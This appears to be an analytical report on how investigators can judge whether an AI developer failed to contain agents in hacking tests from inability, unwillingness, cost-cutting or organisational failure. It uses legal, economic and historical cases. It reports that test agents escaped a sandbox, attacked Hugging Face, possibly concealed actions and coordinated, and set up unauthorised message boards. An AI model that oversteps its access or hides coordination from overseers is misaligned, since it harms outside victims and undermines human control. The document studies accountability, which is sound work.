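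Vaughan found that NASA's own procedures allowed most of the actions that looked like violations from outside, such as waiving a restriction on launches. She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, people conformed to the rules and culture of their workplace while their idea of acceptable risk shifted, so nobody had to decide to take a risk they considered unacceptable. She also says the way NASA divided up information kept its senior officials from seeing how serious the problem was.

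The evening before the launch is harder to explain with this account. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and reversed the recommendation, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned a Thiokol vice president in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause deaths. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan should have based her explanation on power rather than culture, because managers had overruled people who understood the danger.

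Vaughan would reply that the managers demanded the kind of numerical proof that NASA always demanded, and the engineers didn't have it. But engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, and that evening they had to show that it was unsafe. Vaughan's explanation therefore seems stronger for the years of accepted damage than for the final decision, which Perrow explains better. An investigator may need both explanations for one accident.

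AISI's decision to keep allowing open internet access as its models improved looks more like gradual normalisation. An investigator can check for this elsewhere by arranging a developer's decisions about unusual agent behaviour by date and seeing whether staff kept accepting slightly worse behaviour. It would count in their favour if they had written down beforehand what would make them stop. Normalisation explains why people did not feel they were taking a risk, but it does not excuse the managers whose job was to notice that the limit on acceptable behaviour had moved.

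### Three warnings

How to classify an organisational failure depends on why the people who could act didn't know what others in the organisation knew. Three versions of the same accident illustrate this. In each, the developer has a clear duty to keep its test agents off the internet and could disconnect them at any time.

Suppose an engineer notices strange traffic on Monday and posts a note in her team's chat. Her colleagues assume that the security team has seen it, but the security team doesn't read that chat. On Thursday an agent attacks another company. The developer was neither unable nor unwilling to stop the agent, because it had the means to do so and nobody with authority chose to let the agent continue. If the engineer was a supervisor, OSHA's approach might count her knowledge as the company's, but that would affect the company's liability, not what caused the failure.

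The same failure would be inability if no competent person could have understood the traffic at the time, no matter how many people had seen the note. It would be unwillingness if an earlier incident had shown the executives that warnings were getting stuck in team chats and they had done nothing about it. The first time this happened, they could say they hadn't known about the problem.

Suppose the head of testing reads an engineer's note warning that the network is probably open, agrees, and lets the run finish because the results are due on Friday. This is unwillingness and not really an organisational failure, because the knowledge reached someone who could act on it. If the company had given her the authority to decide, her decision was the company's, even if the chief executive never heard of it. If company rules required her to report the problem to someone more senior, she broke them,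 and the investigator should find out whether executives had tolerated or rewarded such behaviour before.

But suppose she spent an hour examining the logs and wrongly concluded that the traffic was harmless. Her mistake is neither inability nor unwillingness on the company's part. The substitution test is useful here because other experienced test managers can look at the same logs, without knowing what happened next, and say what they would have done.

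Suppose a company has a safety desk that is supposed to read every warning. Its only analyst left in March, and to save money, executives twice refused to replace him. In June an engineer sends the desk a note about an open network, and nobody reads it. To her, this looks the same as a warning that was never passed on. The executives didn't know about the open network, but they knew that warnings would go unread while dangerous tests continued. That makes the failure unwillingness, specifically cost avoidance. It would probably not count as deliberate ignorance under *Global-Tech*, and is better described as indifference, because the executives may not have believed that any particular network was open.

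If the company had advertised the job for months and found nobody qualified, it would have been unable to staff the desk, though it could still have postponed the tests. If two departments had each thought the other was hiring, the failure would again be neither inability nor unwillingness. The vacancy alone proves little, because every company has some vacant posts. The best evidence would be the refused request, especially if the executives learned from it that nobody was reading the warnings.

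## Fourth question: did leaving out precautions save money or time?

A refused budget request is useful evidence because it shows that somebody weighed a danger against a cost. Most omitted precautions leave no record this clear, so the investigator has to estimate what the developer stood to gain by leaving the precaution out and look for signs that the gain influenced the decision.

### What a calculating firm would do

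The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of the calculating offender in a 1968 paper on crime and punishment. He treated an offence as a gamble that people take when they expect to gain more from it than they lose through punishment. A firm that reasons this way complies with a rule when

C < p × F

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authorities catch and penalise the firm, and F is the total penalty. The simple version assumes the firm is indifferent to risk, so a one-in-five chance of losing $25 million is as bad for it as a certain loss of $5 million.

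Suppose securing a test environment would delay a project, and the delay would cost the developer $5 million, which is probably low for a leading developer. Whether the developer has a financial reason to accept the delay depends on how much it could legally be made to pay for going ahead.

The penalty clause of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The four kinds of violation are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the firm's own framework. One violation of each kind, at the maximum, would cost $4 million, which is still less than the cost of the delay. An earlier version of the bill capped the penalty at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy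 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). At that maximum, a single violation could have cost the developer twice what it saved.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under an older statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to each pay $2,500 for every proven violation.

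The table shows how many violations the authorities would have to prove, at the maximum penalty, before the expected penalties reached $5 million.

| Law | If a penalty is certain | If there is one chance in five of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 ($1 million each) | 5 | 25 |
| RAISE Act ($1 million, then $3 million each) | 3 | 9 |
| Unfair Competition Law, one defendant ($2,500 each) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
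| Unfair Competition Law, two defendants ($5,000 for the pair) | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The New York figures assume that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent", even within one lawsuit. If a court applied the higher ceiling only after an earlier judgment, the figures would be the same as for SB 53. The one-in-five chance of detection is also an assumption, but detection is far from certain, as Anthropic's unnoticed intrusions show.

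Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law depend largely on what a court counts as one violation. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, they would total $3.5 million. Both totals are less than the cost of a $5 million delay.

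But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading its users and the public, and a court can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counted OpenAI's messages the same way, a false assurance sent to a thousand customers could cost the two defendants as much as the delay.

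### Adding the other losses

A firm that breaks the rules may also lose customers, face lawsuits and have to suspend its service. For example, suppose a developer has annual revenue of about $550 million, just above the threshold for most of SB 53's duties. If its failure came to light, it might pay $10 million to settle lawsuits and lose $7 million of business from customers who no longer trust it. Shutting its service for two days would lose another $3 million in sales, at about $1.5 million a day. These assumed losses total $20 million.

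At one chance in five, the developer's total loss has to reach $25 million before complying saves money. Penalties now have to make up only $5 million of that, so the number of violations that must be proved falls from 25 to 5 under SB 53, and from 5,000 to 1,000 under the Unfair Competition Law with two defendants. If the other losses exceed $25 million, complying saves money even if nobody proves a violation.

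For a larger developer, the risk of lost sales can by itself outweigh the saving from leaving out precautions. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so a one-in-five chance of losing one day's sales would be enough. However, a containment failure may not interrupt sales. OpenAI reported that the July events did not affect the availability of its products. Its losses came from delayed research and repairs.

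Damage to a firm's reputation can also raise its cost of capital. In *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, Bouwmeester and Matthaei cite earlier research in which firms with more violations paid more for both debt and equity. Even a small increase would matter to a company that borrows heavily, since an extra 0.05 percentage points of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $5 million a year.

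A lawsuit can take away what a firm gained by leaving out precautions, as well as add a penalty. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. Giving up profits would not deter a calculating firm if it were the only sanction. A firm that saved $5 million and had a one-in-five chance of having to return it would expect to return only $1 million. A court order to change the firm's practices may matter more, because the firm then has to pay for the precaution anyway and has gained only time.

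Other states can add to the total. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The case does not concern containment, but PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, so 500 violations would match the $5 million. Suing an executive personally could also affect his decisions in a way that fining the company does not.

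Cost avoidance is a less likely explanation when a firm stood to lose far more than it could save, because a firm that understood the danger and cared only about money would have paid for the precaution. OpenAI's pauses and repairs last summer probably cost it much more than monitoring its hacking tests would have. This suggests that OpenAI underestimated the danger, although it doesn't rule out a wish to save money. A manager who wrongly thinks an escape has one chance in a thousand may skip a precaution to save $5 million. A manager may also gain personally from finishing on time, while the company bears the loss if something goes wrong.

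### How much precaution was reasonable?

Becker's formula counts only what the firm itself expects to lose. To decide whether a firm should have taken a precaution, one must also count the harm to other people.

American negligence law has a well-known formula for this. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss (L). An owner who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

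B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the comparison should use the reduction. Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the chance that an agent escapes from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and an escape would do $80 million of harm to outsiders. The precaution prevents $6.4 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. But if the firm expects to pay only a $1 million penalty after an escape, the precaution saves it $80,000 in expected penalties, and a firm that follows Becker's formula would leave it out.

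British safety law requires more precaution than the Hand formula. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to make roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner could use this excuse only by showing that the money, time or trouble needed to avert the risk was grossly disproportionate to it. If the precaution in the example cost $10 million, the firm could leave it out under the Hand formula, because the cost would exceed the $6.4 million benefit. It probably couldn't under the British test, because $10 million is less than twice the benefit and a court would be unlikely to call that grossly disproportionate.

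British law now applies this test to employers generally, but only for risks to health and safety, so it would not cover an agent that only stole data. An investigator can still use the reasoning, which suits AI because nobody in early 2026 could have reliably estimated the chance that an agent would escape. Under the Hand formula, a developer with a low estimate can defend almost any omission unless somebody proves the estimate wrong. The British test requires the developer to show that the precaution was out of all proportion to the risk, so not knowing the risk helps the developer less. That seems fairer to outsiders such as Hugging Face, who never agreed to the risk.

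The developers argue that hacking tests also protect the public. Either standard can take this into account by counting lost information as part of the sacrifice. If a precaution makes a test worthless, the developer loses much more than the money spent on computing power. This is a good defence for leaving out a classifier that blocks all hacking, but a poor one for leaving out a monitor that only watches.

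A firm can fail both tests through an honest miscalculation, so an investigator who wants to know the motive has to look at how the firm made its decision.

### Traces in the records

Rejected budget requests are the most direct evidence that a company left out precautions to save money, but it is easy to read too much into them. Security teams often ask for more than a company can fund, and managers may refuse one safeguard to pay for a more urgent one. It helps to check what else the company approved in the same budget round and how clearly staff described the danger in the request. A manager who turned down "additional monitoring capacity" may not have known that hacking tests were running unwatched. If staff stated this plainly and the manager cited only cost when refusing, the case for cost avoidance is much stronger. A lack of rejected requests is weaker evidence that cost was not the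 reason, since staff who expect a refusal may stop asking.

A company may also monitor only the products that earn money. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges something similar about OpenAI, that it puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" in experiments and training.

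The word "deliberately" is fair for the classifiers, but OpenAI had a reason for removing them that was unrelated to money. That reason does not explain the lack of monitors, because monitoring would not have changed the scores unless staff stopped a run.

OpenAI may have made an honest mistake about where the danger lay. It concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents, which can work with a company's real code, whereas the agents in hacking tests were supposed to be confined to a sandbox. Watching the coding agents first would have been reasonable. OpenAI also monitored training runs. Neither these nor the internal coding work was a product for sale, so the company had not simply protected its revenue and ignored the rest.

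One way to choose between these readings is to compare the precautions a firm left out with those it paid for. A firm trying to save money should drop its expensive precautions and keep the cheap ones. OpenAI paid to monitor its coding agents, but left its public product's safety instructions out of the hacking tests, although they would have cost almost nothing to add. A simple wish to save money explains this poorly. A belief that the sandbox was enough, or a wish to keep test scores high, explains it better. A risk assessment from before the incident could confirm that OpenAI trusted the sandbox if it ranked the tests as low risk and gave reasons. A memo showing that OpenAI considered the tests dangerous but postponed monitoring because of its computing cost would instead suggest that it was saving money.

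Deadlines that override checks are a sign that a firm wanted to save time. The attorney general blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but so far this is an allegation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the technology. He also spoke of preparing for similar developments elsewhere, and he was speaking to reporters after the incident. A general feeling of urgency is weak evidence about any particular decision, and people who feel urgency about a danger may hurry to build defences against it.

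The schedule is better evidence. An investigator can find out which checks a project had to pass, whether it failed any, and whether its dates then moved. If the dates never moved and someone repeatedly waived the checks, meeting the deadline probably took priority. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training environments in April is evidence that its deadlines could move, at least for that kind of work. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after it found the package server compromised. The staff may have been rushing, or they may have believed their repairs had worked. Messages about why the tests had to resume on 7 July would help show which.

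OpenAI has publicly responded to the lawsuit by saying that California singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This response helps the company if its rivals made the same mistake independently, but much less if they all left out the same precautions because they were competing with each other.

### Pay tied to the share price

Executives who receive much of their pay in shares or share options profit when the share price rises, so a precaution that delays a product may cost them money personally. Leaving out a precaution may also cost them money, since a scandal can push the price down.

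Bouwmeester and Matthaei tested the connection with data on fines that US agencies imposed between 2000 and 2025. They matched the fines, including those on subsidiaries, with the pay of executives at the parent companies. Their final sample contained 6,150 yearly observations from 684 US-listed firms. They looked mainly at changes within each firm over time, so lasting differences between firms could not produce the result.

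They found that a 20 per cent increase in the share of pay tied to equity, for example from 40 to 48 per cent of the total, was associated with 16.5 per cent more fines. That is about one extra fine a year for the average firm in the sample, which received 5.7. Fines were also more frequent when an executive's wealth was more sensitive to the share price. Higher fixed salaries, relative to the size of the firm, were associated with fewer fines.

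The 40 per cent example is unusual for these firms, where equity made up 84 per cent of pay on average. A 20 per cent increase from there would take it above 100 per cent, so the result is of little use for predicting what would happen if a typical firm in the sample moved further towards equity pay.

The data also include only violations that an agency detected and fined, at firms fined at least once during the period. The link was stronger when Bouwmeester and Matthaei compared fines with pay one year earlier, but with pay two years earlier it was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because fewer observations remained. It also lost significance when they accounted for the size of the fines, though that model fitted the data poorly. When they split the sample at the 2008 financial crisis, most results were insignificant and the relationship appeared to change afterwards. That change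 makes it particularly hard to apply the study to AI developers, whose executives all received their pay after 2008.

The study has another weakness as evidence of unwillingness. Bouwmeester and Matthaei acknowledge that a firm may break a rule through ignorance or a technical malfunction, but they assume such cases are rare and disregard them. They also could not observe what the executives did. Their results are consistent with executives who tolerate violations to raise the share price, but also with executives who expand a business faster than its staff can learn the rules, which would be closer to organisational failure.

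Equity pay is therefore weak evidence about a single AI developer. Technology companies commonly pay staff in shares, so the practice hardly distinguishes a careless developer from a careful one. An investigator would learn more from the pay terms of the manager who approved the test. If the manager's bonus depended on finishing by a certain date, with no allowance for safety delays, the manager had a personal reason to let the test go ahead.

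## How to obtain the evidence and weigh a claim of inability

Bonus terms, test schedules and refused budget requests are in the developer's own files. The developer also knows better than anyone what its engineers could have built. After a containment failure, it benefits from understating this, because a regulator that believes nobody could have contained the agents will probably ask for a smaller penalty and allow more time for repairs.

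Developers have the opposite incentive when they talk to customers and investors, who want to hear that the technology is under control. An investigator can therefore compare what a developer told different audiences. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI said this before July, it could not later argue that no one could have contained the agents without explaining why it gave that assurance.

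Regulators of car exhaust have also had to tell inability from unwillingness. In one case the carmakers' claim that they couldn't comply was partly true, and in another a real technical difficulty ended in fraud.

### Two claims about car engines

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust of their 1975 models by 90 per cent from 1970 levels. No carmaker could yet do this, and Congress hoped that a fixed deadline would force them to learn how. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency could give a company one extra year, but only if the company established that effective technology was not available and had also made every good-faith effort to comply. Congress thus treated inability and unwillingness as separate questions, and a company that failed because it never tried would not qualify.

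William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, refused the extra year in May 1972. His staff had adjusted the companies' own test results using assumptions about, for example, how fast catalytic converters (devices that clean exhaust gas) would wear out, and predicted that the cars could meet the limits. International Harvester, General Motors, Chrysler and Ford challenged the decision in court.

According to ELR's summary, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges found that the carmakers had shown by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the technology was not available. They also found that Ruckelshaus had not offset this evidence. The companies had to make their case first, but the agency could then reject it only by showing that its own prediction was reliable. The court sent the question of the extra year back to the agency instead of granting the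 year itself.

The judges also compared the harm from each possible mistake. If the agency wrongly granted the extra year, the air would stay dirtier for a while. If it wrongly refused, a large company might have to stop selling cars. The judges expected the government to prevent this by relaxing the limits for everyone at the last moment. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its rivals, might then have spent heavily to meet a strict limit that the government relaxed to suit the slowest company.

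Ruckelshaus granted the one-year extension in April 1973 but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Most 1975 models had catalytic converters. The interim limits were weaker than the original ones, which Congress later postponed until about 1980, so the converters don't prove that the original limits were feasible. The carmakers were probably right that they couldn't make the full cut on every model by the deadline, but they were able to make a large improvement by then.

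Ruckelshaus had some reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In late 1972, a new Honda engine met the 1975 limits in government tests. Honda's car was very small, so this was weak evidence about heavy American cars, but Honda later modified the engine of a large Chevrolet, and that car also met the limits.

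An AI developer that claims inability should likewise have to say exactly what it could not do, by what date and for which tests. Even if OpenAI could not have built a flawless package server by July, that would not explain why it did not monitor the tests. It makes sense for the developer to present its case first, since it holds the records. But the regulator then needs staff who can test the developer's claims independently, or it may lose, as Ruckelshaus did, even if it is right about the engineering.

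In 2006, Volkswagen engineers working on a diesel for the American market also realised that they could not meet a new limit, in their case on nitrogen oxides, and still have a car that enough people would buy. The company accepted this in a statement of facts when it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. Some rivals cleaned the exhaust with a urea solution, which added cost and took up space. Volkswagen could have done the same, postponed the car or stayed out of the American diesel market. Instead, its engineers wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during it.

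The engineers' inability was real, but it applied only to a car with the price and features the company wanted. The cheating began when they had to decide what to do about the shortfall. An investigator who asked only whether the engineering was hard would have received a truthful answer and missed the fraud. AI developers face the same kind of decision when a team learns that its sandbox isn't good enough and somebody has to choose whether to delay the test, pay for more protection or go ahead.

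Researchers at West Virginia University found the first clear evidence against Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They reported in 2014 that a Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit could be met on the road. Volkswagen told regulators for more than a year that the cause was technical, and recalled cars to install new software. California's air regulator tested the recalled cars and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the following year without a proper explanation.

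A developer that runs replay tests on its own records has a great deal of control over the result, much like a carmaker whose software detects the official test. An outsider should therefore choose which records and settings to use.

### What each kind of observer can see

| Observer | What they can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Published reports, court papers, and accounts from victims | The developer chooses most of what is published |
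| Invited evaluators | Internal records, unpublished reports and staff, as far as the developer agrees | The developer influences the questions and may remove text |
| Whistleblowers | Messages, meetings and refused requests in their own part of the company | They see only part of the company and take a personal risk |
| Regulators with subpoenas | Any records the law allows them to demand | The company can dispute the demand, which takes time |

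The public can learn most from people who have their own records. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline of the break-in, and a victim's records are among the few that the developer does not control. But those records show only what the agents did to the victim, not what the developer's managers knew.

Invited evaluators can see much more, on terms they negotiate with the developer. Wijk and colleagues were scheduled to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

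Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain a lot about why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why OpenAI failed to stop them, which someone choosing among the four causes needs to know.

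OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what Wijk and colleagues published. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. They were free to tell readers whether a removal mattered, and they write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The evaluators also faced limits unrelated to redaction. They could not run the research model that led the attack, and they had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the evaluators could not rule out that it had misled them.

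Any invited evaluator faces a conflict of interest, which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator can rely on such a report's findings about the agents but should not treat the absence of findings about the company as a good sign.

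Being on site still helped, because several OpenAI researchers told them that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That is a useful lead on what the company knew, although the researchers may have noticed the pattern only when they looked back in July.

METR has worked with Anthropic under several arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove text from it, but did neither.

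Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models were not capable enough rather than because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone relying on the public version would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's precautions.

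Anthropic has since widened METR's access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team from 15 October, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence.

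The same project shows how much freedom a developer has in describing its own abilities. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but had less than doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just short of a doubling. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speed-up was greater. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out most of this doubt. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a related point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

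Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

This is a good argument against letting METR stand in for a regulator, but a weaker one against using its findings as evidence, because METR has published conclusions unfavorable to its hosts. Preparing for an outside review can also make a company examine its own records more closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the transcripts containing its fourth intrusion while assembling records for METR, before the search of 481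 million transcripts.

Whistleblowers can supply evidence that invited evaluators usually miss, such as a manager's reply to a warning. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told California's regulator about the test-recognising software, against instructions from superiors in Germany. California now protects AI employees who report certain dangers or violations. But an employee sees only part of the company, so an investigator should use the account mainly to decide which documents to request. General warnings are less useful. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but a belief that AI in general is moving too fast doesn't show who knew of a hole in a particular sandbox.

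### The dispute over OpenAI's records

A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and in principle it can cover everything that an invitation leaves out. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. It served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company seven weeks later.

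The state says in its complaint that OpenAI gave it very little in response to its subpoenas: public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. None of these would show who inside the company knew what. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations.

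OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to the affected organisations. It also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. That may all be true, but the evaluators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their report can't replace the records the state wants.

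The sharpest disagreement is over the number of incidents. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to the state but had published 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knows of roughly a third of them. The figures may not be comparable, though, because one published incident could include several losses of control, and in many of the unpublished cases the agent may never have left OpenAI's own systems. A list with the date and severity of each event would settle this. The dates matter most, because 50 losses of control before July would make it very hard for OpenAI to say that the attack had taken it by surprise, while 50 found by better monitors in the autumn would count partly in its favour.

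Withholding records is weak evidence of guilt. Lawyers advise most companies under investigation to hand over no more than they must, and OpenAI's files may describe unrepaired flaws in other companies' software. A merely cautious company may therefore respond at first much like one hiding a deliberate choice. Releasing only the helpful parts of a file, or still refusing after a judge had ordered OpenAI to comply, would be more revealing. The lawsuit gives the state more power to get the facts, since it can question managers under oath and ask the court to enforce its requests.

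Even full access would not be enough to give a clear answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control. An investigator therefore usually has to infer from the developer's actions whether it was unable or unwilling to contain its agents.

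### Ranking the signs

Evidence helps distinguish inability from unwillingness only if it is much more likely under one than the other. By that standard, the best evidence is how a developer responds to an offer of help. Suppose a public institute gives it a tested design for a monitor. A developer that lacked the knowledge should adopt the design quickly, while one that was avoiding the burden of monitoring will find reasons to wait.

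However, the investigator should offer only the missing knowledge and let the developer pay to run the monitor. If the institute also paid for the computing power, a developer that had only wanted to save money would accept as readily as one that had not known how to build a monitor. A developer that accepts but still has no monitor months later may have an organisational failure, especially if the design went to a team with no authority to install it.

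The next evidence to weigh is how the developer behaves after penalties rise. A developer that was avoiding the cost of compliance should improve quickly, because it could have complied all along. One that can't comply should either show little change or stop running the tests. Volkswagen gave technical explanations for more than a year but admitted the truth within months once it risked being unable to sell its new diesels. An improvement that takes a year is less clear evidence, since higher penalties also give a developer that can't comply a reason to invest in learning how.

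Penalties must also be the main thing that changed. Developers know the start date and penalties of New York's law in advance, so an investigator could look for precautions that suddenly appear around that date. The changes developers made in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret, because public anger, new knowledge and the threat of legal action all came within weeks of each other.

A peer's success can refute a claim that something was impossible, as the BMW did. But comparison with peers can't show why a developer fell behind, because unwillingness and organisational failure would both have that result. The comparison is also useful only if the peers are independent. If the American carmakers conspired to hold back pollution controls, as the Justice Department alleged, their equally poor results were no evidence that better results were impossible.

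Useful comparisons between developers are becoming easier to make. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. An investigator could use a study of this kind to see which precautions at least one developer had in place before the summer. It would prove less if no developer had taken a given precaution. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. They may have chosen these methods because nothing better existed or because they were the cheapest.

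The weakest of these signs is usually a developer's record of costly steps before the incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument about such steps in October between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biological information, a delayed model and its support for SB 53. Calvin had listed conduct that pointed the other way, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and the removal of a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risks were acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

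Both lists are evidence of the company's general character, but neither shows whether a manager chose to leave a hacking test unmonitored. A developer may care deeply about preventing biological weapons and still neglect its sandboxes. A costly step is better evidence if it concerned the same hazard and the company took it before anyone was watching. For example, if a developer had cancelled a profitable test in March because its network was insecure, its claim in July that it had not known about another hole would be more believable.

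### A worked example with invented numbers

Investigators can combine such signs using Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each cause, multiply it by the chance of seeing the sign if that cause were the real one, and scale the results to add up to 100 per cent. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has enough data on containment failures to estimate them.

Suppose a developer had no monitor on its hacking tests and says it did not know how to build one. The investigator initially assigns a probability of 50 per cent to inability, 25 per cent to unwillingness and 25 per cent to organisational failure. Then the government threatens a large fine, and the developer has a working monitor within two weeks. The investigator also learns that a similar developer had such a monitor before the incident.

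| | Inability | Unwillingness | Organisational failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of a repair within two weeks | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Probability after the quick repair | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a peer already had a monitor | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability after both signs | 6% | 56% | 38% |

In the first step, the products are 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 for inability, 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 for unwillingness and 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 for organisational failure. They add up to 0.30, so the probability of inability is 0.05 / 0.30, or 17 per cent. The peer's monitor then makes inability much less likely, but unwillingness is still one and a half times as likely as organisational failure because this sign is equally probable under both.

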